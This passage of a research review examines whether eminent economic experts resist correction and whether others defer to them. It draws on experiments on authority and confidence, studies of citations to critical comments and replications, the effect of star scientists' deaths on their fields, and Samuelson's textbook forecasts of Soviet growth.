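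Fame may still be correlated with stubbornness. If broadcasters' preference for confident guests leads them to choose hedgehogs, the best-known experts will be slower to revise than their colleagues, but they would be just as slow if they were unknown.

### Power and the feeling of expertise

Feeling powerful can make people less willing to take advice. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) first reports a survey of working professionals, in which those who said they had more power took less advice, according to their coworkers. In two later experiments, participants who were given a sense of power gave less weight to advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In one of the experiments, their final answers were also less accurate.

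Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, also found that people who felt powerful discounted experts' advice as much as novices', while other participants gave the experts' advice more weight. Those who felt powerful seemed to treat the adviser as a competitor. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative, they gave more weight to the experts.

These experiments studied power rather than reputation, so they are at least as relevant to the ministers who receive advice as to the experts who give it. Participants also felt powerful only briefly, and decades of deference could have larger or smaller effects.

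In *When Self-Perceptions of Expertise Increase Closed-Minded Cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) argued that society allows experts to be dogmatic, so people who feel like experts allow themselves to be dogmatic too. Their six experiments supported this idea. For example, people who had just done well on a quiz described themselves as less open to other views on the subject. But when Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated the work in *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)*, the effect appeared with only some of the methods for making people feel like experts. Participants also only described how open-minded they were, and nobody checked whether they revised a forecast. This evidence is too weak to support the claim that eminence makes experts closed-minded.

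In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) studied people much closer to government, who worked for the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Both organizations are explicitly committed to using evidence. The researchers gave participants a small table of results and asked what it showed. Some were told the table was about whether a skin cream worked, and others were told the same numbers were about whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty. The professionals read the table less accurately when it was about the minimum wage, and their mistakes tended to suit their political views.

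Reputation cannot explain these errors, because the participants had no public forecast to defend. The professionals' answers about skin cream showed that they could do the arithmetic, but strong prior beliefs led them to misread contrary evidence. An adviser who misreads evidence in this way will not revise, however little a reversal would harm her reputation. In another experiment, Banuri and colleagues had professionals discuss problems together before answering, and found signs that discussion reduces some of these biases.

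## How authority affects the people who judge the advice

An adviser who misreads the evidence does less harm if officials, academic reviewers, investors or voters notice and object. The critics' fourth premise is that these people object less when the adviser is eminent or sounds sure. Researchers can test this more directly than the premise about reputation, because they can easily change the name attached to a statement but cannot make experts famous at random.

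### The same words under another name

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements on subjects such as inequality, free markets and intellectual property. The statements were real quotations, mostly from prominent mainstream economists, and most criticised some part of mainstream economics. For each statement, some participants saw a mainstream author's name, some saw a less mainstream author's name, and some saw no name. For example, some saw a passage from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* attributed to Karl Marx. Fewer than a dozen people wrote in about a wrong attribution.

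Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.6 when a statement carried a mainstream name. In their 2019 working paper, Javdani and Chang report that switching to a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.26 points, equivalent to about one economist in four moving down a step, such as from "agree" to "neutral". Removing the name lowered it by 0.41 points. Agreement fell for 12 of the 15 statements with the less mainstream name and for all 15 with no name.

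The researchers then asked the economists on what grounds people should reject a claim. 82% said on its substance alone, while about 18% would also consider the author's views. The two groups had reacted almost identically to the names, so the economists who believed that only content should count were no better at ignoring the source.

### Were the economists wrong to look at the name?

The main objection is that trusting a good source is reasonable when you cannot check a claim yourself. Suppose that an expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions in her field correctly, a minister answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert is right and the minister wrong on 32% of questions (0.8 × 0.4), and the reverse is true on 12% (0.2 × 0.6). The expert is therefore right in 73% of their disagreements (0.32 / 0.44), so the minister should follow her when they disagree.

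Javdani and Chang tried to rule out this explanation with three tests. In the first, they reasoned that a more credible source should make people surer of their answers, and found that the names had no effect on stated confidence. This is weak evidence, because a credible source can also make people less sure. An economist who gives a claim a 70% chance of being true should become surer on learning that a respected colleague made it, but one who gives it a 30% chance might move to 45% and become less sure. Across a mixed group, the two changes could largely cancel out.

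The second test compared economists whose research area matched a statement's subject with those whose area did not. Both groups reacted equally to the names. Specialists know more, so they should rely less on the names, but they were only 5% of a standard deviation more confident in their answers than the others. If they barely felt better informed about such broad statements, there is little reason to expect them to rely less on the names.

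The third test is much better. When a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one, agreement fell by about 0.05 of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and 0.36 among those on the far right. The replacement authors were often to the left of the originals. An author's reliability cannot depend on the reader's politics, so at least some of these economists misjudged it. However, removing the name reduced agreement by similar amounts across the political spectrum. Javdani and Chang attribute that reduction to authority bias, but reasonable trust in a good source would also produce a similar drop on the left and right.

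The experiment is therefore good evidence that economists' politics affect whom they believe, but it cannot show that they trust authority too much. The researchers also told the no-name group that they had withheld the sources so that participants would judge only the content, which may have made this group more critical. And criticism of mainstream economics deserves some extra weight when it comes from a mainstream economist, who has less reason to make it. A cleaner test would use claims already known to be true or false and count how often a famous name led economists to accept a false one.

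*Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* (IZA, 2025) summarises a similar experiment that Javdani and Chang later ran on 2,735 economics students in ten countries. Agreement again fell when the mainstream name was removed or replaced with a less mainstream one. When the source was less mainstream, agreement fell more than twice as much among doctoral students as among undergraduates and master's students. Yet doctoral students were the most likely to say that arguments should be judged on substance alone (76%, against 62% of master's students and 55% of undergraduates).

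Economics training may teach students to distrust outsiders, or students who already distrust outsiders may be more likely to stay on for a doctorate. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations because they compared different students at one time rather than following the same ones through their degrees. Doctoral students also recognise more names, and an undergraduate who has never heard of an author has less to react to.

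### One manuscript, three versions

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an eminent author's name makes academic reviewers less likely to object to a paper, even though objecting is part of their job and they can read the whole argument. The study used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a junior colleague at his university who had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or neither. Reviewers in this comparison returned 313 reports.

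| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

With no author named, 2% of reviewers would have accepted the paper as it stood, compared with 21% when Smith was named. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the conclusions as better supported by the data, although the data were the same in every version. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author raises reviewers' opinion of everything about the paper. Reviewers were probably not trying to flatter Smith, because Smith would never learn who they were.

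Nobody knows how good the paper was, so the experiment cannot show which group of reviewers rated it most accurately. If a laureate's papers are usually sound, a busy reader has good reason to take the author's name into account. A reviewer has less reason to do so, because the editor of a journal that shows authors' names already knows that Smith is eminent, and asks for a review to learn what a careful reader finds in the manuscript. If reviewers rate the paper higher because of the name and the editor also gives weight to it, Smith's reputation counts twice.

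This experiment tested only one paper by one laureate, and the effect may be smaller in ordinary reviewing. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and the paper no longer did significantly worse under his name than with no name, though Smith's advantage remained. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, an observational study of 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences, found that newcomers to a conference were underrepresented where reviewers could see authors' names.

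This evidence comes closer than any other on the fourth premise to what the critics claim, because recommending rejection is a form of objection, and reviewers did it far less often for the eminent author. They wrote anonymously and had nothing to fear. A junior official who doubts a senior adviser's forecast has to say so to someone who may influence her career, so she probably has more reason to keep quiet than these reviewers did.

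### Confidence and checking

Advisers without a famous name can still gain influence by sounding sure. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. Some advisers were about 95% sure of their answers and others about 30% sure. In each group, some were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the correct answer each time.

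Participants found advisers who were wrong less credible if they had been confident, rating them 2.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for the unsure ones. Among advisers who were right, the confident ones did slightly better, with 4.0 against 3.7. But advisers can apparently lose credibility and still keep a good deal of influence. People moved about halfway towards the advice of someone they had just seen get it wrong five times in a row, and they moved about as far for confident advisers as for unsure ones.

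In a second experiment, 377 people did a similar task, but only some of them learned the answers for free. Those who learned nothing about their adviser's accuracy moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% towards an unsure one. Whether the advice was right made no difference, because they had no way to know.

A third group could give up one of the lottery tickets they had earned for accuracy in return for feedback. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% got feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The researchers assigned the advisers at random, so confidence itself must have discouraged checking. People who never got feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers' advice and 42% of the way towards unsure advisers' advice. Among those who did get feedback, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved, but they had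 chosen to check and may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Guessing weights for lottery tickets is very different from setting a budget. But feedback on economic advice usually comes late and takes effort to interpret, so ministers' situation is more like that of the participants who had to pay for feedback than that of those who got it free.

### Single figures and ranges

If confident advice is more persuasive, advisers have a reason to leave out their uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, lists six practices that contribute to it:

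- *conventional certitude*: everyone agrees to treat a prediction as true, although it may not be
- *duelling certitudes*: rival analysts make contradictory predictions, each without admitting doubt
- *conflating science and advocacy*: analysts choose assumptions to support a policy they already favour
- *wishful extrapolation*: analysts assume without good grounds that a finding will hold in other places or times
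- *illogical certitude*: a firm conclusion rests on a mistake in reasoning
- *media overreach*: journalists report a finding too early or exaggerate it

Manski's main example of conventional certitude is the single figure that CBO gives Congress for the cost of a bill. In remarks that the National Academies published, he speculated that CBO's analysts know they should add a range but may think members of Congress cannot deal with one. The analysts may also not want to disturb an arrangement that has given them a reputation for impartiality. Manski thinks continuing to give a single figure is unwise because politicians will not take the figures at face value forever. He thinks CBO would do better to admit the uncertainty before a disgruntled group in Congress exposes it.

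He also blames the audience. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes him as writing in 1995 that the public "rewards those who offer simple analyses leading to unequivocal policy recommendations". If so, an adviser who admits doubt will lose influence to one who does not.

Experiments with the public suggest that this fear is exaggerated, provided the adviser uses numbers. In four experiments reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 4,249 people read short texts about figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some read only the estimate, 1,484,000. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

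Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 of a standard deviation and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and trust in its producers by 0.21. Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate did not measurably lower trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

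An adviser who wants to be honest should state a range rather than add a vague warning, because a minister who quotes a forecast of "between 1% and 6%" will find the doubt harder to hide. Bean's caveat about the Treasury's Brexit analysis was vague, and Osborne found it easy to leave out.

These experiments do not fully answer Manski's worry. They were about present facts, while ministers mostly want forecasts, whose ranges are often much wider. Each participant also saw only one source. An adviser who gives a range may keep a minister's trust when she is the only adviser, but lose the argument when a colleague offers a single figure.

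### When many advisers copy one expert

A group can become less accurate when its members follow a better-informed expert, even though each member becomes more accurate. Suppose that an expert has an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, while five advisers each have a 70% chance and make their mistakes independently. The majority of the advisers will be right 84% of the time. If every adviser hears the expert's opinion first and adopts it, each adviser's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%.

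| What the minister relies on | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One adviser judging independently | 70% |
| The expert alone | 80% |
| The majority of five advisers who copy the expert | 80% |
| The majority of five advisers judging independently | 84% |
| The expert, unless at least four of the five independent advisers disagree | 88% |

The last row shows the best use of the expert. The minister follows her most of the time and overrules her only when nearly everyone else disagrees. If the advisers copy her, the minister never overrules her and learns nothing from their five additional opinions.

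Agreement among advisers also becomes misleading when they copy the expert. If yes and no are equally likely to begin with, five independent advisers who all agree will be wrong only about once in seventy times, while five who have copied the expert will always agree and will be wrong once in five. A minister who doesn't know about the copying will be much too sure that their shared answer is right.

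The advisers in this example copy others only because it makes their own answers more accurate, whereas in the herding models they might copy to protect their reputations. Telling advisers to be less deferential may not help much, since each of them has good reason to defer. Collecting their opinions before they hear the expert's would work better.

### Private forecasters and the Federal Reserve

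Economists at banks cannot easily avoid hearing the Federal Reserve's opinion first, because it publishes statements and minutes, its officials give speeches, and its interest-rate decisions matter a great deal to the banks' clients. Milo (2026), in *Fed Communication and Market Attention*, used language models to analyse more than 300,000 reports that 26 forecasting teams wrote over 26 years. On average, a quarter of the teams' research was about the Fed. The share rose from 20% to 40% in the run-up to the Fed's interest-rate announcements, when the teams also wrote less independent research on the economy.

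Milo then compared teams that made forecasts on the same day. When a team devoted 15 percentage points more of its research to the Fed, its typical error over the next three quarters was 0.02 points smaller for the Fed's interest rate, but 0.05 points larger for economic growth and 0.14 points larger for inflation. These effects are small and may not all be due to attention, because the teams that concentrate on the Fed could be worse at forecasting the economy. But Milo also found that Fed communications move forecasters' views of the economy towards the Fed's own, because forecasters turn to the topics it emphasises.

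The Fed uses surveys of private forecasters, whose forecasts are most useful to it when they rest on separate research. Forecasters who study whatever the Fed is talking about are a weaker check on it, because they are likely to overlook the same things. Fed officials may then take the forecasters' agreement as confirmation when it partly reflects what the officials themselves have said.

Each forecaster still has good reason to listen to the Fed. *The attention of the Fed* found that over short horizons the Fed pays closer attention to incoming information than professional forecasters do. Jarociński and Karadi (2026), in *Monetary policy surprises with imperfect information*, found that the Fed's announcements give markets new information about the economy.

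Markets respond to a speaker's office as well as to how informative the speaker is. *Authority, Attention, and the Origins of Monetary Policy Surprises*, a Banque de France working paper, examined public remarks by members of the Fed's board since 1961. Speeches by members other than the chair attracted little press coverage or market reaction, yet their tone predicted errors in interest rate forecasts, so forecasters could have made smaller errors by listening to them. When one of these members became chair, their remarks drew more attention and stopped predicting errors, presumably because forecasters had begun to take them into account. Promotion is unlikely to have changed the speaker's ability, which makes this unusually clean evidence that people respond to the office.

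The Fed has recently begun to say less. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that this will turn markets' attention from the Fed to economic data. If Milo is right, private forecasters should become slightly worse at predicting interest rates and slightly better at predicting growth and inflation.

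## Whether published criticism corrects economic research

Academics, like private forecasters, can act as a check on official economics, because they can test and criticise in print the research that advisers rely on. The critics' fifth premise is that such criticism does not make up for experts' overconfidence or for other people's deference to them. The premise matters for policy because politicians sometimes quote published findings that later prove mistaken, such as Reinhart and Rogoff's figures on public debt.

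### Comments in a leading journal

In *Is economics self-correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) studied comments in the American Economic Review, one of the most prestigious economics journals. A comment is a short paper that challenges an earlier paper in the same journal, often by reanalysing its data. Between 2010 and 2020, the journal published 56 comments on 53 papers, and the original authors replied to 37 of the comments.

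In a 2023 version of the study, Ankel-Peters and colleagues report that after a comment appeared, the original paper received an average of 74 citations a year and the comment received 7. One famous paper, on colonial institutions by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, raises the average for the originals, but the medians, 37 and 5, are still far apart.

On average, a comment received 14% as many citations as the paper it criticised. The percentage was lowest for comments on the most famous papers, and the comment on the paper by Acemoglu and his co-authors received only 3%. No comment reached 40%, and the four above 30% all criticised papers with relatively few citations. The original authors cited their own criticised papers in 190 later articles, but only 22 of those also cited the comment.

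An adviser who relies on survey articles would hear of the criticism somewhat more often. But even the Journal of Economic Literature, which specialises in surveys, cited comments only 31% as often as the original papers.

Criticism also did not visibly reduce the originals' influence. In 46 of the 56 cases, the original received more citations per year after the comment than before it. The researchers also read every exchange and judged which comments were serious enough that anyone citing the original should mention them. They saw no general fall in citations after those comments either.

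### What citation counts can miss

Ankel-Peters and colleagues mostly judged the trends by eye, because they were looking for a sharp drop. But a comment can reduce a paper's citations even if they keep rising. For example, if citations grew from 50 a year to 60 after a comment but would have grown to 80 without it, the comment reduced them by 20 a year.

To check for such losses, the researchers compared the 20 most cited originals with other papers from the same journal issues and found similar citation trends. They also ran formal tests on 40 originals. The citation trend changed significantly for 23 of them after the comment, but citations went on to fall significantly for only five. This might be a weak sign of correction, though citations to many papers level off with age.

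A more basic problem is that economists may cite a paper without believing it, for example because they use its method or because it started a debate. The researchers used a program to classify the citing passages. It labelled 94% as merely mentioning the original, 4% as supporting it and fewer than 1% as disputing it. Few economists openly disagreed with the criticised papers, but these labels don't show how many still believed them.

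Some critics may also be wrong. The researchers surveyed 209 authors from both sides, and 119 responded. Critics and original authors differed sharply over whether people citing the original paper should also cite the comment, and they often disagreed about whether the original's main contribution had survived. Most published replies either did not acknowledge the problem or accepted part of it but disputed its importance. One original author complained that the critics had found results both for and against the paper but published only the most negative one.

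Even Ankel-Peters and colleagues often found the exchanges confusing. An adviser who has only an afternoon is unlikely to work out who is right, so she may keep using the original paper even if she knows about the comment.

### A comparison with unreplicated papers

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, estimated how many citations a paper would have received if nobody had rechecked it. They took 204 economics papers that other researchers had tried to replicate and searched 112,000 papers without replications for ones with similar citations in each year before the replication. If a paper received 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years, a candidate with 2, 6 and 7 is a better match than one with 1, 4 and 10. All three papers have the same total, but the yearly differences add up to 2 for the first candidate and 4 for the second.

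The replicators believed they had refuted the original in 54% of the cases. In the rest, they confirmed it or obtained mixed results. Coupé and Reed compared each paper's citations after the replication with those of its matches, and found no evidence that the refuted papers did worse than the others. Of 58 further estimates using various methods and periods, 47 favoured the refuted papers, including the only four that were statistically significant. These estimates reuse many of the same papers, so they provide much less evidence than 58 separate tests would.

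Coupé and Reed later revised their method. In *Do Replications Make a Difference?* (2023), their preferred estimates showed that papers that failed to replicate received more citations than the others. With looser matching, they found a citation penalty, but it was small and statistically insignificant.

The closest comparisons in the 2022 study provide little evidence about famous work, because good matches are easier to find for papers with few citations. Half the replicated papers in those comparisons had six or fewer citations in total when the replication appeared. Losing one citation a year would matter to such a paper, but the authors estimate that their best test had only about a 64% chance of detecting a loss of that size over three years. It would almost certainly have detected a loss of two a year.

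One possible explanation is that few people knew about the replications. However, replicated papers received 0.5 to 2 more citations a year than their matches, which suggests that the replications drew attention to them. Replicators may also have chosen papers that were about to become popular anyway.

### Why few critics come forward

Most published findings are never formally checked. *Replication Studies in Economics* (Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues, 2018) found that only one in a thousand papers published in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014 was a replication. Mistakes are much more common than replications. One large project that rechecked published studies found coding errors in about a quarter of them, and the original results held up in about 70% of its re-analyses. More experienced checkers tended to find lower reproducibility, so the checkers' inexperience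 probably doesn't explain the failures.

Comments have also become rarer. They made up more than 10% of the papers in the American Economic Review in the 1980s but only 2% to 3% in recent years. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked everyone who had edited the journal since 1985 about the decline. All replied, and none recalled an explicit change of policy.

Several of the editors blamed incentives. Orley Ashenfelter said that comments are tedious to referee and that he believed they earn fewer "points" than other publications in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt said that a critic can expect months of argument with the original authors, and that many people doubt a comment looks strong on a CV. He suspected that many economists would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one "explicitly or implicitly".

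Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, likewise suggested that authors may now expand what used to be comments into regular papers. Pinelopi Goldberg offered a more reassuring hypothesis, that published papers have become longer and more rigorous and leave fewer questions open. Esther Duflo said that the journal publishes comments when they overturn very influential results or contribute to methodology.

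Moffitt's and Bernanke's answers suggest that the study could have missed some criticism, because it counted only papers with "comment" in the title. However, Ankel-Peters and colleagues searched this journal and other top journals for replications published in other forms and found few. That search would not have found new papers that criticise an old one without replicating it, but an adviser who looks up the original could easily miss them too, especially when the criticism is implicit.

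A critic who does write a comment has to face the original authors before publication, because the journal asks them to referee it alongside other reviewers. This can catch misunderstandings, but the original authors are usually much more senior than their critics:

| Average when the comment appeared | Original authors | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Years since doctorate | 15 | 9 |
| Papers in the five leading journals | 6.0 | 1.4 |
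| Citations in the previous year | 855 | 277 |
| Share with fewer than 100 citations that year | 22% | 63% |

A young economist without a permanent job may not think a dispute with such senior people is worthwhile. Some critics had bad experiences. One said that "the more powerful of the two" original authors would not engage with the substance of the criticism. But when the original authors published no reply, both sides mostly described their contact as positive or neutral.

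Economists also commonly believe that replications attract fewer citations than original research, a belief that could discourage critics even if it is wrong. Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024), in *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?*, tested it on 428 replications and obtained a wide range of estimates.

The seniority gap does not prove that eminence deters critics. Authors in a leading journal are an eminent group to begin with, and the figures leave out critics who stayed silent.

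### When a star scientist dies

A better test would compare the same field with and without its leading figure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this for the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The title paraphrases the physicist Max Planck, who said that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The study identified 452 leading researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared the narrow subfields in which they had worked with similar subfields whose leading researchers were still alive.

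After a star researcher died, former collaborators published 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while people who had never worked with the star published 9% more. Most of the growth came from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield. Their papers addressed its central topics but drew on newer ideas and on research from outside it. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that eventually ranked among the most cited 1%, while their number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

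The stars' eminence did more to keep non-collaborators out than any control over money or journals. After the stars died, non-collaborators' output rose by 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by 4% in the subfields of the others, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure who is still alive.

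Outsiders might also stay away because they expect an able rival to make the best discoveries first. That would be ordinary competition rather than deference, and it could explain why the most eminent stars had the largest effect. But the star's established competitors in the subfield accounted for little of the growth, which counts against this explanation because they seem best placed to take over the unfinished work.

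The study by Azoulay and colleagues does not show that stars suppress corrections. The newcomers brought in new ideas, but an indirect measure based on citations suggests that they did not radically disrupt the existing research. They also did not publish more in total, so their new papers partly replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues warn that fields where people work alone or in very small teams may behave differently. That could apply to economics, since the criticised papers in the American Economic Review averaged about two authors.

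Planck's own claim also has little support. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than newcomers do.

### What authors lose when they are wrong

Criticism has a much larger effect when a journal retracts the paper. Coupé and Reed cite two studies which estimated that retraction cut biomedical papers' yearly citations by 65% and 69%. A retraction is an official verdict, whereas readers of a comment and a reply must decide for themselves who is right. But journals retract only the worst papers, so a comment might not have the same effect even if the journal endorsed it.

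*The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay et al., 2017) found that eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than less distinguished ones after a retraction for fraud or misconduct, but it found no evidence of a difference after an honest mistake. Within a team, however, eminence may help. Coupé and Reed cite another study in which less eminent co-authors suffered larger citation penalties when a paper was retracted.

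For premise 5, honest mistakes matter more than fraud, since most flawed economic advice involves no misconduct. Admitting an honest mistake seems to do researchers little harm. Coupé and Reed describe a study in which a retraction reduced citations to the authors' earlier work by 6.9% a year, but had no such effect when the authors had reported the error themselves. Authors who report their own errors may have made less serious ones, so honesty may not explain the whole difference.

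Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) found that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication would damage their reputation, and that admitting the mistake is less damaging than not admitting it. Some of the economists who resisted critical comments may therefore have been trying to avoid a loss of reputation that conceding the point would largely have prevented. Telling researchers about these findings would be an easy way to encourage correction, though it would not help with authors who sincerely believe they were right.

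### Eminent and obscure papers

Eminence does not seem to be the main obstacle, because most comments are little cited even when the critics have more standing than the authors. In 15 of the debates that Ankel-Peters and colleagues studied, the critics were ahead on at least one measure of publications or citations. Their comments received 22% as many citations as the originals, so nearly four-fifths of the papers that cited the original did not cite the comment. In the other 41 debates, comments received about 11% as many citations as the originals. Standing may explain some of this difference, but comments on less famous papers are cited relatively more anyway, and less eminent authors probably write more of those papers.

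Criticism also seems not to reduce citations to obscure papers, since Coupé and Reed found no clear citation penalty in a sample of papers with very few citations. The evidence from psychology is similar, although the critics there had unusual authority. In a well-known project, many laboratories repeated 100 experiments, and only 36% produced a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Coupé and Reed describe three studies of later citations to the original papers. Two found no difference between papers that replicated and papers that did not. The third, which added replications from economics and general science journals, found that the papers that failed to replicate were cited more.

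Published criticism therefore seems to do little to correct research, whether or not the author is eminent. Eminent authors probably hinder correction at an earlier stage, by discouraging outsiders from entering their field. More of their errors may also get into print, if reviewers are usually as lenient with famous authors as they were with Vernon Smith.

The American Economic Review now links to new comments on a paper from that paper's web page. An adviser who looks up the paper there can see that someone has challenged it, which she would be unlikely to learn from other papers that cite it.

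## Three cases in economic advice before 2014

To learn what happens when governments and the public have relied on a claim that turns out to be wrong, researchers have to follow the claim from the day an expert made it until somebody corrected it, which citation counts cannot do. Historians, official evaluators and rival economists have done this for a bestselling textbook's forecasts of Soviet growth, the failure to foresee the 2008 financial crisis, and the economics of the budget cuts that followed it. In each case eminent people were wrong and the evidence against them appeared at a known time, so we can ask whether their eminence delayed the correction.

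### Samuelson's forecasts of Soviet growth

Paul Samuelson, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1970, wrote the most popular economics textbook of the postwar decades. According to figures in Club Troppo's *Samuelson's Progress 1948* (2009), the seven editions from 1961 to 1980 sold 2.3 million copies. In the 1961 edition, Samuelson put Soviet output at about half of American output but growing faster, and included a graph projecting both into the future.

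Samuelson gave each country a range of possible growth rates. In *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, Levy and Peart (2006) read two dates off each graph for when the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. The earlier date combines the fastest Soviet growth with the slowest American growth, and the later one combines the fastest growth for both. The dates for 1980 come from Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010).

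| Edition | Earlier date | Later date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

After nineteen years, the earlier date was only one year closer.

The forecast was less firm than its critics suggest. Both dates in the 1961 edition are based on Soviet growth at the top of Samuelson's range. With slower growth, the overtaking would have come after 1997 or not at all, though Marginal Revolution treats 1997 as the late end of the forecast. The dates are also very sensitive to the growth rates. An economy half the size of another needs about 70/g years to catch up if it grows g percentage points faster, which means 23 years at 3 points, 35 at 2 and 70 at 1. To catch up by the dates in the 1961 edition, the Soviet economy would therefore have had to grow 2 or 3 points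 faster for decades.

Samuelson noticed that the forecast was going wrong. A note in the 1967 edition explained that American growth seemed to have been at the top of its range since 1960, while Soviet growth might have been at the bottom "because of bad weather and crops" and a shorter working week. The 1970 edition repeated the excuse and restarted the graph from that year. According to Marginal Revolution, later editions never acknowledged that the earlier forecasts had failed. Even the 1989 edition, which Samuelson wrote with William Nordhaus, claimed that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive", as Bryan Caplan recalls in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*

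Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks from 1960 to 1980 had the Soviet economy growing faster than the American one, yet kept the ratio of their sizes constant. A student could have spotted the inconsistency without knowing anything about Russia, because an economy that starts at half the size of another and grows 2 percentage points faster for twenty years should reach about three-quarters of its size.

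The common defence that official figures misled everyone is fairly convincing for the 1961 edition. Time reported that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, estimated Soviet output at around 45% of American output and its growth since 1950 at 7% a year, at least twice the American rate. Even so, Dulles expected Soviet output to reach only 55% of the American level by 1970, and at that pace it would not have caught up until after 2000.

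The defence is much weaker for later editions. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, shows that in January 1964 the CIA reported a sharp slowdown, with growth below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of this and growth partly recovered, but by 1966 Abram Bergson of Harvard, the leading academic specialist, called the slowdown a "very familiar fact". In 1970 the CIA estimated that Soviet output had risen from 48% of American output in 1961 to 51% in 1969. At that rate the Soviet Union would have caught up in about 2058. This estimate was available to Samuelson for the 1980 edition, which put the catch-up date between 2002 and 2012. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA probably overstated the size of the Soviet economy, but the worst mistake in the textbook was the forecast of continued fast growth, which the official figures already contradicted.

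The economist Brad DeLong offered a different defence, which Caplan disputes in *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* on Bet On It. DeLong argued that the forecasts were reasonable under standard growth theory because the Soviet Union invested more of its output, and so could grow faster even if it used its factories less efficiently. But in the standard model, extra investment raises growth only for a time. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital, a common assumption, a country that doubles the share of output it invests ends up about 41% richer than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but less than a doubling.

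Samuelson's eminence does not explain the error well, because a less famous author made it too. Campbell McConnell's textbook put Soviet output at half of American output in 1963, reported faster Soviet growth through at least ten editions, and still put Soviet output at half in 1990. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, whose textbooks were further to the left, avoided the mistake. Levy and Peart conclude that the error came partly from simple models that assume every economy is efficient. Caplan suspects that political sympathy mattered more. McConnell may have copied Samuelson, in which case authority did play a part, but the similarity of the two books cannot show whether he did.

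Fame may have made it easier for Samuelson to avoid admitting the failure. In *Credo of a Lucky Textbook Author* (1997), he replied to Mark Skousen, a critic whose article had discussed the book's treatment of Soviet growth. Samuelson did not mention the Soviet forecasts, but argued that historians should judge people by what they knew at the time. By that standard, his 1961 forecast was reasonable and his 1980 one was not. He also risked little by repeating the forecast, since each edition put the Soviet overtaking so far in the future that teachers would buy several more editions before anyone could check it.

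### Warnings before the crash of 2008

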